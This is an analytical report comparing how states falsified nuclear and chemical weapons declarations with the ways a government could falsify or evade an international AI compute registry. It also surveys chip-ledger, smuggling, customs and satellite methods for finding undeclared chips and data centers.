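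Cost seems the best general explanation, though governments rarely say why they did not make a request. In Syria, OPCW members also lacked good enough information, just as the IAEA had in Iraq. Hidden bombs give off no signal that satellites can detect, and the OPCW's list of suspected locations grew to more than 100 only after the government changed.

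## What exposed the false declarations, and what did not

In the cases so far, outsiders took from two months to about twenty years to discover what a government had left out or misstated. The table measures that delay from the start of the undeclared work, or from the false report if the state had no duty to declare before then. It also includes South Africa in 1991 and Iraq in 2002, whose declarations outsiders doubted even though neither state had a nuclear weapons program by then.

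| Case | What the state declared | What it hid | What first exposed it | Time to exposure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Reactor fuel and four places at Tuwaitha | Enrichment plants and bomb design | Postwar inspections, a defector and aerial photographs | About 10 years | Forced dismantling, with more concealment until 1995 |
| Iran, enrichment | Its other plants and most of its uranium | Natanz, centrifuge tests and uranium from China | Exiles and foreign intelligence | 17 years | Partial admissions, while enrichment went on |
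| Iran, weapons-related sites | Nothing at these places | Uranium work and storage | The archive Israel took, then IAEA samples | About 20 years | A non-compliance finding in 2025, with questions still open |
| North Korea, 1992 | One plutonium campaign | At least two more | IAEA samples from the declared plant | About 2 months | Refused inspections, then nuclear weapons |
| Syria, chemical weapons | About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals | Bombs, ingredients and sites | OPCW interviews and samples | Under 1 year for the first gaps, 12 for the bombs | 20 amendments and more sarin attacks |
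| Syria, al-Kibar | A small reactor in Damascus | A large reactor and 73 tonnes of uranium | Israeli and American intelligence | About 7 years | Bombing, burial and silence until Assad fell |
| Iran since June 2025 | Its enriched uranium and a plant at Isfahan | Unknown | Nothing so far | Unknown | No inspection of either by November 2026 |
| South Africa, 1991 | Its uranium, accurately | A past bomb program it did not have to report | Its president's speech | No violation found | Open access and an audit |
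| Iraq, 2002 | No nuclear program since 1991 | No active program | Nothing to expose | No program found | Invasion |

Some of these entries depend on definitions. Iran began its centrifuge program in 1985, but it arguably broke no reporting rule until it left the Chinese uranium out of its accounts in 1991. Counting from 1991 would cut the 17 years to 11. It is also unclear who exposed Natanz first. The exiles announced it in August 2002, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the United States had reportedly briefed the IAEA on Iran's secret work nearly three months earlier. Other governments had been passing on hints since the early 1990s.

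### Four types of reporting failure

The failures fall into four types, and each leaves inspectors with different evidence to work from.

Before 1991, Iraq kept an accurate account of its declared fuel while running a hidden program. Iran did much the same, hiding enrichment plants and weapons-related sites. Closer checks on declared fuel do not help expose hidden programs. For that, inspectors need information about where to look, then access to the building, then samples.

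North Korea gave a false figure for a plant that inspectors could enter. Syria's chemical declaration similarly listed a real program but understated it. The best check on a false figure is to compare different traces of the same work, such as a product, its waste and the date of production. Inspectors do not need a tip to do this, which is probably why they caught North Korea so quickly. Operating records can also be used to check figures, and in South Africa they helped clear an honest government whose figures did not add up.

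Syria did not declare its activity at al-Kibar. It did keep accounts of its small reactor in Damascus, so its case differs from Iraq's partly in degree. But Iraq's secret program shared a site and even a reactor with its declared one, while al-Kibar shared neither with Syria's declared program. Only satellite images, informants and purchase records could lead anyone to al-Kibar, and sampling became useful once someone had identified the site.

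Iran's declaration of its enriched uranium can no longer be checked, though it may have been entirely accurate. Satellite images can show activity on the roads, and intelligence agencies may know where some of the uranium is, but nobody can establish the amount without measuring it again. In November 2026, Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume its obligations (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

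The agency has lost track of nuclear fuel before. According to Findlay (2015), *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, it announced in September 1981 that it could no longer verify the fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. Pakistan had begun making its own fuel outside safeguards, and India posed a similar problem. Both governments accepted extra measures under pressure, and within nine months the agency reported significant progress. Neither country was being bombed at the time, so this precedent offers only limited hope for Iran.

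### Audits of declared items

Routine auditing did not expose any of the large hidden programs in the table. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, examined Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya and credited the IAEA with detecting only North Korea's violation. Roberts also noted that the agency appeared to have met its formal deadlines for detecting diversion in all four countries. It could meet them because they applied to declared material, which the violations mostly did not involve.

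Audits can catch hidden work that leaves traces at a declared site, as routine swipe samples did in Damascus, but a careful government can avoid leaving such traces.

Audits are still useful, because they may be the reason governments build separate plants. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no case in about fifty years of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards, the kind the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, although dozens of states had such plants. The most natural explanation is that governments expected inspectors to notice, though many of them probably never wanted a bomb.

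Baker treats Iraq's 1990 crash program as a plan that Iraq never carried out, but Iraqi engineers had already cut into one safeguarded fuel element. If that counts as an attempt, it is the only one in the record, and the coalition's bombing stopped it before inspectors had a chance to detect it.

### Statements that physical evidence can contradict

The table is good evidence that a false declaration is better than none. Within about two months, samples contradicted North Korea's account of a single campaign. Later samples contradicted Iran's claim that it had developed centrifuges without uranium and Syria's claim that it had given up its whole chemical arsenal. In a smaller example from Baker, Iran told the agency that nothing had happened at a suspected location during a certain period, but commercial satellite images showed activity there. At al-Kibar, where Syria had declared nothing,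 the agency took three years to conclude that the building was "very likely" a reactor.

But the contrast between two months and three years exaggerates the effect, because North Korea let inspectors work inside an intact plant, while Syria allowed one visit to a site it had already cleared. A government that has studied the North Korean case would probably give fewer details and clean its sites more thoroughly, although Iran tried cleaning and mostly failed.

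A contradiction also shows that a statement is false but not how much material is missing, as with North Korea's plutonium. Some statements, such as Iraq's about the explosives it said it had used, leave inspectors nothing to measure.

So the claim holds if the declaration is specific, the evidence lasts and inspectors can reach it. Whoever drafts the reporting rules controls only the first of these conditions. A rule that requires dates, quantities and operating logs gives a dishonest government more figures to keep consistent, and adds little work for an honest one that keeps good records anyway.

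### What governments did once exposed

Exposure alone did not bring any government in the table that hid a large program back into full compliance. Iraq returned to compliance only after losing a war, and Syria only after a change of government. The North Korean and Iranian cases are still open.

Exposure may have changed Iran's behavior without bringing it into compliance. The IAEA dates the end of Iran's structured weapons work to the early 2000s, around the time the exiles revealed Natanz. But the United States invaded neighboring Iraq in 2003, which gave Iran another strong reason for caution.

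Detection looks more effective in the minor cases. Findlay counts eight non-compliance cases between 1991 and 2015, five of them serious. The other three, in Romania, South Korea and Egypt, each ended after a single written or oral report. By then, the agency had written 65 reports on Iraq, 57 on North Korea and 53 on Iran.

South Korea is the most interesting of the minor cases because it reported itself. In 2004, as it brought the Additional Protocol into force, it disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium as recently as 2000 and had done other undeclared experiments as far back as 1979. It said the scientists had not told senior officials. If that is true, the government did not know its earlier accounts were false. The Board expressed "serious concern" but did not report South Korea to the Security Council.

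Libya, one of the five serious cases, also complied, but it had decided to before the IAEA's discovery. According to a review published by the Belfer Center, Libya agreed in secret talks with the United States and Britain to end its weapons program, and those governments then informed the agency. Governments seem to comply after detection mainly when they have little to lose or have already decided to stop.

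Roberts argues that a potential violator cares less about being caught than about what happens next, and borrows the question "after detection, what?" from an older article on arms control. Often, very little has happened. Findlay shows that support on the IAEA Board for a non-compliance finding fell with each vote, from Iraq in 1991 to North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011. There were only four votes, and the evidence differed from case to case. But the Belfer Center review reports that Israel bombed the al-Kibar reactor partly because it would not rely on an uncertain process at the IAEA and the Security Council for its security. If so, weak enforcement also helped deprive the agency of its best chance to inspect the reactor.

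### Baker's record of violations caught and missed

Baker's study covers more treaties than the cases above. Baker wrote it mainly as a contractor for the AI company OpenAI, to find out what nuclear verification could teach the designers of AI agreements. The counts, which run to early 2023, are as follows:

- Seven states sought nuclear weapons while members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Comprehensive safeguards alone missed secret plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. They caught North Korea. No state acquired a bomb while still a member.
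- Only one state, Iran, is known to have done serious undeclared work while applying the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA detected it.
- Under the American–Russian missile treaties with on-site inspections, there was one allegation of serious secret cheating. The United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile, about five years after the work began.
- No state has clearly broken a nuclear test ban, though there is mixed evidence about a possible test in 1979. The international sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

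Baker concludes that the strongest widely used system in each of the three areas (nonproliferation, missiles and testing) has had no known major failure, while weaker predecessors had several. This description is accurate, but there are too few cases to support much confidence. If a system has caught all n known violations, and each had the same independent chance of detection, the lowest detection rate consistent with the record at the usual 95 percent confidence level is 0.05^(1/n). That is about 61 percent for the six North Korean tests and 5 percent for the single Iranian case under the Additional Protocol.

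The Iranian case is also weaker than it looks. Baker noted in 2023 that nobody yet knew how long the agency had taken to find the undeclared work. For Varamin, it turned out to be about twenty years. The protocol let inspectors take samples at the Iranian sites, but much of the information that led them there came from Israel.

Counts also depend on how the analyst sorts the cases. Baker finds that intelligence tips prompted the search for undeclared plants in three of four countries, including North Korea, whereas Roberts treats North Korea as the agency's one success. Both classifications are defensible, because the agency's samples exposed the false plutonium figure and American images exposed the waste sites. There is also no agreed list of violators. Goldschmidt, in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, asks whether the Board ever found South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance. Findlay's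 eight cases and Baker's seven weapon-seekers have six states in common, but Findlay and Baker refer to different South Korean activities.

### Violations and restraint that leave no case

The cases also have a selection problem that more careful counting cannot fix. The table leaves out governments that successfully hid a program and governments that considered cheating but decided against it because inspectors might find out.

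Suppose that twenty governments are tempted to cheat. Ten decide the risk is too great, ten go ahead, and outsiders eventually expose five of those. A historian would see only the five exposed violators. Missing the five who got away with it makes verification look better at detecting cheating than it is, and missing the ten who held back makes it look worse at deterring it. Nobody knows the real numbers, so we can't tell which error is larger.

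The delays in the table have a similar bias. They come only from exposed programs, so the typical secret may last longer than these delays.

The sensor network's record is the most trustworthy of Baker's counts because analysts can compare its detections with North Korea's test announcements, which are independent of the sensors. There is no such list for hidden enrichment plants.

Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear secrets remain. The first is that governments that build a bomb usually want others to know. Of the ten states that have built one, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. The second is that new leaders tend to reveal what their predecessors hid. The first argument is fairly strong for finished weapons, but it does not cover a stalled program or a hidden stock of uranium. Syria's 73 tonnes of uranium, which came to light three years after Baker wrote,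 fit the second argument well, but they also show its weakness, because they stayed hidden as long as the government lasted.

States also choose which inspections to accept. According to the Belfer Center review, none of the non-compliance cases it examined involved a state with an Additional Protocol in force. The protocol may well deter cheating, but a government planning to cheat would also have had good reason not to adopt it.

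Even for states that have adopted the protocol, the agency often reaches no firm conclusion. For 2021, 132 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, and the agency was still evaluating 60 of them for undeclared nuclear activities. When it finishes an evaluation, it states that all of the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The Belfer Center review suggests that the agency could more easily defend saying only that it had found no indication of anything undeclared.

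## What a national compute registry would record, and how a government could falsify it

No international body keeps a list of the world's AI chips, so what a compute registry would record is still a matter of proposals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with AI risk, make a detailed proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Chip owners or data center operators would tell a central regulator which AI chips they own and where those chips are. After a sale, they would also report the new owner and location. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in under a year, given political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks.

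Scher and Thiergart also suggest a list of data centers that have no AI chips but could be converted to use them. One possible threshold is a power draw of 1 MW, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s. That is small for a data center, but several small sites could train a model together over a network. They give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that might still matter.

A chip's owner and location don't show how it is being used, so some proposals add usage records. A basic record would list the model, the project, the size of the job, and whether the chips were training the model or running a finished one. A much fuller record would contain everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data and saved copies of the model at intermediate stages. Companies and governments would be far more reluctant to keep the fuller record for outsiders, because it would contain their most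 valuable secrets.

### A hardware list modeled on nuclear inventories

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. One is the physical inventory listing, an itemized list of the nuclear material at a plant. Her equivalent, a Hardware Inventory Report, would list a data center's chips along with its other processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Listing the supporting equipment would let inspectors check the chip count against it. If a site had cooling for 20,000 chips but listed only 10,000, its operator would need to explain the difference.

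Krawec rates this tool as hard to introduce because it needs a central authority that can make companies report, and none exists. She rates a public database of news, research papers and shipping information as much easier, since researchers could build one without anyone's permission.

In her version, AI developers or data center operators would report confidentially and directly to the international authority. Nuclear operators' figures, by contrast, reach the IAEA through a national office, which could alter them. Direct reporting would prevent that, but it helps only if a company is willing to report something its government wants hidden.

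### What governments already collect

The European Union already has a compulsory register of data centers to track energy and water use. A European Commission regulation requires operators to report every data center with at least 500 kW of installed computing power. They give its owner, operator and location, its energy and water use, and a measure of server capacity, but not the number of AI chips. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) notes that the EU's data center rules focus on sustainability, and that its AI Act regulates AI systems and models "without addressing computing".

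Many operators missed the first round of reporting, in 2024. EY and Borderstep's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability* (2025), a study for the European Commission, had data from 770 data centers, or 35 percent of an estimated 2,199. The share was 73 percent in Germany, 50 percent in France, 15 percent in Ireland and 7 percent in Sweden. Six member states provided no usable data.

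The 35 percent is not a compliance rate, because the estimated total includes an unknown number of data centers too small to have to report. Only 608 of the 770 were on record as larger than 500 kW. The total also comes partly from a voluntary commercial directory. No member state could tell EY and Borderstep how many data centers operated on its territory, which is a more serious problem for a registry than the low response.

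Some of the submitted figures look wrong. Data centers reported an average of 17,075 kW of installed computing power, but their computing equipment used an average of 15.5 million kWh over the year, equivalent to a steady 1,760 kW, or about 10 percent of capacity. The medians give about 48 percent, which is much more believable. A few operators may have entered their capacity in the wrong unit, an error EY and Borderstep suspected elsewhere in the data. This check is possible only because the form asked for both capacity and energy use, and a registry could use the same method to catch false entries.

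Gaps also arise because the operator of a building may not know what is inside it. Colocation data centers, which made up 54 percent of those reporting, rent space and power to customers who bring their own servers. According to EY and Borderstep, these operators may have no direct access to data about their customers' servers, and contracts typically keep that data confidential. A compute registry could partly avoid this problem by requiring the owner of the chips to report.

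The Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centers, objected that the Netherlands published all of its forms for 2024 even though the EU had promised to keep individual reports confidential. A list of chip locations would be more sensitive than records of water use, because an enemy could use it to choose targets. Iran makes the same argument about disclosing the location of its uranium.

The EU is extending the scheme, but still for environmental reasons. In September 2026 the Commission proposed energy and water ratings for data centers above 500 kW, with the first labels expected in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

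The United States briefly required reporting that was closer to a compute registry. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report the location and total capacity of very large computing clusters. The initial threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision of the calculations. That was at least fifty times the size at which Scher and Thiergart would start listing buildings. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

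China's government probably knows a lot about the country's data centers, because it has coordinated their construction since 2022 under a program called Eastern Data, Western Computing. It is also a large customer of theirs. The American government offers federal land to data center developers. In either country, the government running the registry would also be promoting the data centers in it, much as Iran's atomic energy organization runs the plants it regulates.

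### Smuggled chips

Chip smuggling leaves gaps in a national compute registry even when the government falsifies nothing. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using papers that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. That is about 5,000 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each.

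A US registry based on those papers would have been wrong even though American officials had told the truth. A Chinese registry might well have missed the same chips, because buyers of smuggled chips have good reason not to list them where American officials could see them. The Chinese government could then submit an incomplete list in good faith, or choose not to ask about unlisted chips because it preferred not to know.

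Unintentional gaps like these also help a dishonest government. If a third of operators fail to report and others mix up their units, an inspector who finds an unlisted data center cannot easily tell concealment from poor administration.

### Kinds of false entry

Because chips come in whole numbers, a registry could keep a balance for each data center like the one for nuclear material:

chips unaccounted for = opening count + arrivals − departures − scrapped − closing count

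Suppose a data center starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 4,000, sends 1,000 elsewhere and scraps 500, so it should have 12,500 left. If the government secretly moves 2,000 to an unlisted site, an accurate count would find only 10,500. The government can hide the gap by reporting 12,500 anyway, or by recording 2,500 chips as scrapped instead of 500. Inspectors could expose the false count at any time by counting the chips themselves, but they could expose the false scrapping record only if they had watched the scrapping or could still examine the remains.

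The table matches the main kinds of false or missing entry with the four types of reporting failure in the nuclear and chemical cases.

| Entry | What the registry would get wrong | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted site | It lists every data center but one, accurately | Accurate accounts beside a hidden program, as in Iraq |
| False count | It gives the wrong number of chips at a listed site | A false figure for a declared activity, as in North Korea |
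| Chips written off as scrapped | It removes chips that still work | A false figure, which nobody can check once the evidence is gone |
| Military exemption | It leaves out a whole category of sites, perhaps legally | An undeclared activity, as at al-Kibar |
| Unreported domestic production | It never includes some chips at all | Accurate accounts beside a hidden program |
| Capacity held abroad | It covers chips at home but not those the government uses elsewhere | Accurate accounts beside a hidden program |
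| False usage records | It describes forbidden work as permitted work | A false figure for a declared activity |

The remaining type is a declaration that inspectors can no longer check, such as Iran's declaration of its enriched uranium. Inspectors could also lose the ability to check any entry in a compute registry, even one that was true when the government made it, if the government expelled them or a war kept them out.

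A government would find it harder to supply an omitted site with imported chips, because the foreign seller keeps its own records. A registry could compare these with the buyer's entries, as the IAEA compares the sender's and receiver's reports of a nuclear shipment. A country that makes its own chips can keep them off the list from the start, as Iraq did with the uranium it extracted from its own phosphate ore. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would also register the factories and have companies document each transfer along the supply chain. They estimate that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. A secret plant would be very hard to build, so the more realistic worry is that a known one will underreport its output.

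A military exemption is the easiest gap to exploit because a government could move a forbidden project onto a military base and still truthfully say that its registry was complete. The EU already exempts sites that serve only defense and civil protection from its requirement to publish data center information. Nuclear safeguards agreements contain no such exemption, which let the IAEA reject North Korea's and Syria's appeals to military secrecy. Negotiators of an AI agreement would come under heavy pressure to include one, since armed forces use AI and do not want rivals to know how much computing power they have.

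How a registry treats capacity abroad depends on whether each country lists the data centers on its territory or those its companies run. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value. This is an initial estimate from public data, and investment is only a rough proxy for computing capacity, but the share is too large for a registry to ignore. If both the host country and the operator's country had to list these sites, each government could expose a false count by the other.

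Double listing would still miss governments that rent chips, because each entry would give only the chips' owner and location. Unlike uranium, chips can be used remotely, so a government can pay for computing time in a foreign data center without owning any chips or buildings there. The registry would have to record major customers as well.

Usage records are the easiest entries to falsify without contradicting the physical evidence. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic records could probably be forged, for example by describing one large job as several smaller ones. Inspectors could count every chip and match every serial number without detecting the forgery.

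### When the companies take the government's side

In Syria, the shipping papers for barite contradicted the government's account because nobody had written them to support it. There seem to be many more such documents for checking a compute registry, at least where private companies own the data centers. Chipmakers have invoices, cloud companies have customer bills, and electricity suppliers have meter readings. If a government gave a false count, some of these records should contradict it.

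In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya plans for a worst case in which the party under inspection is "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies". Cankaya also thinks an agreement between rival states could not rely on hardware and software suppliers to resist their own governments.

If the chipmaker, the cloud company and the electricity supplier all follow the government's instructions, their three matching documents are no stronger evidence than one. Krawec's direct reporting would not help either, because the companies would send the international authority whatever figures the government had approved. Independent evidence would have to come from foreign suppliers and customers, insiders willing to talk, or the inspectors' own measurements.

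Assuming that every company would collude is harsh for many countries. Such a conspiracy would involve a great many people, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. Some companies would also resist, if only to protect their foreign customers. But an outsider cannot tell from matching documents whether the companies have colluded, so it makes sense to design the checks for the worst case. Doing so does not imply that companies in any particular country have colluded, and where companies are independent, their records are still useful evidence.

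Cankaya does not demand that inspectors catch everything. The draft assumes that a government that cheats on an agreement wants to stay hidden, so it will hold back if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

A 10 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the penalty is ten times the gain, but the chance has to exceed 80 percent if the penalty is only 1.25 times the gain. The nuclear record suggests the second case may be closer to reality, since exposure often led to years of reports and little else. A registry backed by weak penalties would therefore need very good inspections.

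Falsifying the registry is also less risky if a government can blame a discrepancy on a fault. Cankaya notes that a failed check may come from a cheater, a software error or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. The draft calls for testing to learn how often innocent faults occur, and for an agreed procedure to attribute each discrepancy to error or malice. The IAEA never managed to attribute the discrepancy over North Korea's plutonium to either one.

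### How chips differ from nuclear material

Chips are easier to count than plutonium powder. Measurement error cannot explain a gap in a data center's accounts, so in principle the balance should be exactly zero. Manufacturers also number their chips, so an inspector can check that the chips in a building are the ones on the list and not others borrowed for the day. Scher and Thiergart caution that an ordinary serial number will not stop a determined forger. A secret key inside the chip is better, but someone who extracts it can make another chip pass for the original.

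Finding a chip that is no longer in the registry is harder. Chips leave no radioactive trace like the particles at Varamin, so inspectors who swabbed the walls of an empty hall could not tell which chips had been there, or how many. A running data center needs a lot of power and cooling, but so do other industrial buildings, and from a distance AI chips look much like other computers.

Compute also has no stable equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 1 MW data center filled with new chips three years from now would have about 4,000 H100-equivalents instead of 1,000. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. A threshold that was strict when governments agreed on it could therefore become lax within a few years unless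 they kept lowering it.

The most important difference from nuclear material is that a government can use a permitted chip for forbidden work without moving it. Declared nuclear plants can be misused too, as Iraq showed when it secretly irradiated fuel in a safeguarded reactor. But to make a bomb from declared uranium, a government has to remove the uranium, and the next count should reveal the loss. A chip used to train a banned model overnight is still in its rack the next morning, with the same owner, location and serial number. Once new data has overwritten its memory, the chip itself keeps no record of the training.

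A government could still falsify a registry that listed approved AI models. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a prohibited purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. The registry would then list the chips, data center and model correctly, and only the entry for their use would be false.

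## Finding chips and data centers that a registry leaves out

Syria left the al-Kibar reactor out of its nuclear accounts, and other governments found it through informants and satellite images. A data center missing from a registry would be harder to identify in one respect, because chips leave no residue for inspectors to sample. But its owner would need thousands of chips, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them, so investigators can look for missing chips as well as hidden buildings.

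### Comparing production with declarations

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the companies that every maker of advanced AI chips depends on. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make.

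Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers, server builders and distributors, and comparing them with the clusters that owners declare. For a single country, the comparison would be roughly:

unlisted chips = imports + domestic production − exports − scrapped chips − listed chips

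Scher and colleagues expect this to give some assurance even against a secret state project, because a classified program has probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point. The argument is strongest for a country that imports its chips, since its government cannot alter a foreign seller's invoices. It is weaker for the United States, where Nvidia and several other leading chip designers are based. Inspectors there would also want TSMC's records to see how many chips the designers received.

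Koopmanschap and Barten work through the worldwide figures using *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the American research group Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million AI chips, public information links 15.7 million to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave about a million chips unexplained. If one government had them all, it could fill ten clusters of 100,000 chips.

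The figure of one million is a judgment, given without a calculation. The figures also appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips each count as two or more H100-equivalents, so a million H100-equivalents could be fewer than half a million devices.

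The gap is also small compared with the uncertainty in the total. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have 90 percent intervals that span a factor of about two. An error of 5 percent in the 20.2 million would be about a million, as large as the gap. Much of this uncertainty would disappear under an agreement, because inspectors would have invoices and serial numbers, while Epoch works from company earnings, analysts' estimates and news reports.

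Tracing a chip to its owner does not establish where it is. The ledger links 78 percent of the chips to an owner, but when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had matched only 15 percent to a particular site. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. A list of owners would show all 136,000 under Megaspeed's name, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. They may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that nobody diverted any of them.

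This also limits what we can infer from the million, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That bound makes sense for a government that has to buy chips secretly. But according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If the U.S. government persuaded one of them to help, it could build a secret cluster entirely from chips that the ledger counts as traced.

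### Sampling, smuggling and customs records

Investigators could learn a lot by tracing a random sample of chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes following each sampled chip from the manufacturer to the final data center through contracts, shipping papers and the receiving site's records. It describes tracing every chip as infeasible because chips pass through so many intermediaries and countries.

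Suppose a government has hidden 100,000 chips out of 20 million, or 0.5 percent. The chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one hidden chip is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

The chance of detection reaches 95 percent with a fairly small audit of about 600 chips. But the audit only works if the paper trail for a hidden chip visibly breaks. If the government can forge the receiving site's records, someone has to inspect the chip there.

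Smuggling would also make many chips hard to trace. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimated the total in two ways: from indictments and press reports of diverted chips, and from the number of dealers in China and how much each sold. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close, but both depend on guesses about how much of the trade goes unnoticed. For the first method, Epoch thinks authorities and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 percent of the diversion.

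Epoch AI's ownership figures, which leave out smuggled chips, give China about 5.5 percent of the world's AI compute. Adding the 660,000 raises China's share to about 9 percent. Epoch separately estimates from customs and production data that about 10 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, and 72 percent in the United States. The periods differ, so the close match may be partly luck, but inspectors would hope to see this kind of agreement between two sets of records.

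Customs records can also expose a gap when two governments record the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The comparison worked because Chinese customs officials recorded the imports, and a government with a secret project could tell its officials not to.

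Some Chinese buyers have been just as open. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit trade, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. That is a tiny fraction of any estimate of the total, so open records seem to reveal mainly buyers who make little effort to hide.

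### Chips that a state makes itself

The ledger is weakest when a state makes its own chips, because the seller, the buyer and the registry may all answer to the same government. Epoch AI can start from Nvidia's reported revenue, but for Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, it has to combine estimates from outside analysts.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. At 4 percent, Huawei would still make 400,000 H100-equivalents for every 10 million that Nvidia makes. If outsiders underestimated that output by a quarter, they would miss enough chips for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

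Huawei's dependence on foreign parts gives outsiders another set of records to check. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies (the bare processors) for Chinese AI efforts, sometimes in breach of U.S. rules. Huawei also stockpiled dies and memory before export controls took effect. Investigators could use the imported dies and memory to estimate how many finished chips to expect. The estimate will become less accurate as the stockpile runs out and China makes more of the parts itself.

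A completely secret chip factory is a less immediate worry. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that nobody could hide one for frontier chips today, and they expect this to hold for some years. If simpler chips became good enough for dangerous work, a hidden factory would become feasible, but it would still be easier to find than the data centers it supplied. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. This would also help expose a known factory that underreports its output, because investigators could compare the reported output with what its machines should be able to produce.

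### What satellites can see

If the registry is incomplete, investigators have to look for the buildings that house the missing chips. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat and needs outdoor equipment to remove it. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and typically has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. The building itself needs only about 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that in the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers is therefore unusual.

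Smaller sites look much more ordinary. The table compares how ordinary each site looks with how long that site would take to train a model of a given size. The times assume each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 40 percent of a round 10¹⁵.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
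| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a shipping container | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same, on a larger scale | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

How much a missed site matters depends on what the agreement prohibits. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. A site just below 10 MW would need about eight years to exceed the looser limit, by which time its chips would be obsolete. It could exceed the stricter limit in three days, and a site of 1,000 chips could do so in a month. Satellites could therefore contribute a lot to enforcing the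 looser limit, but they could not enforce the stricter one.

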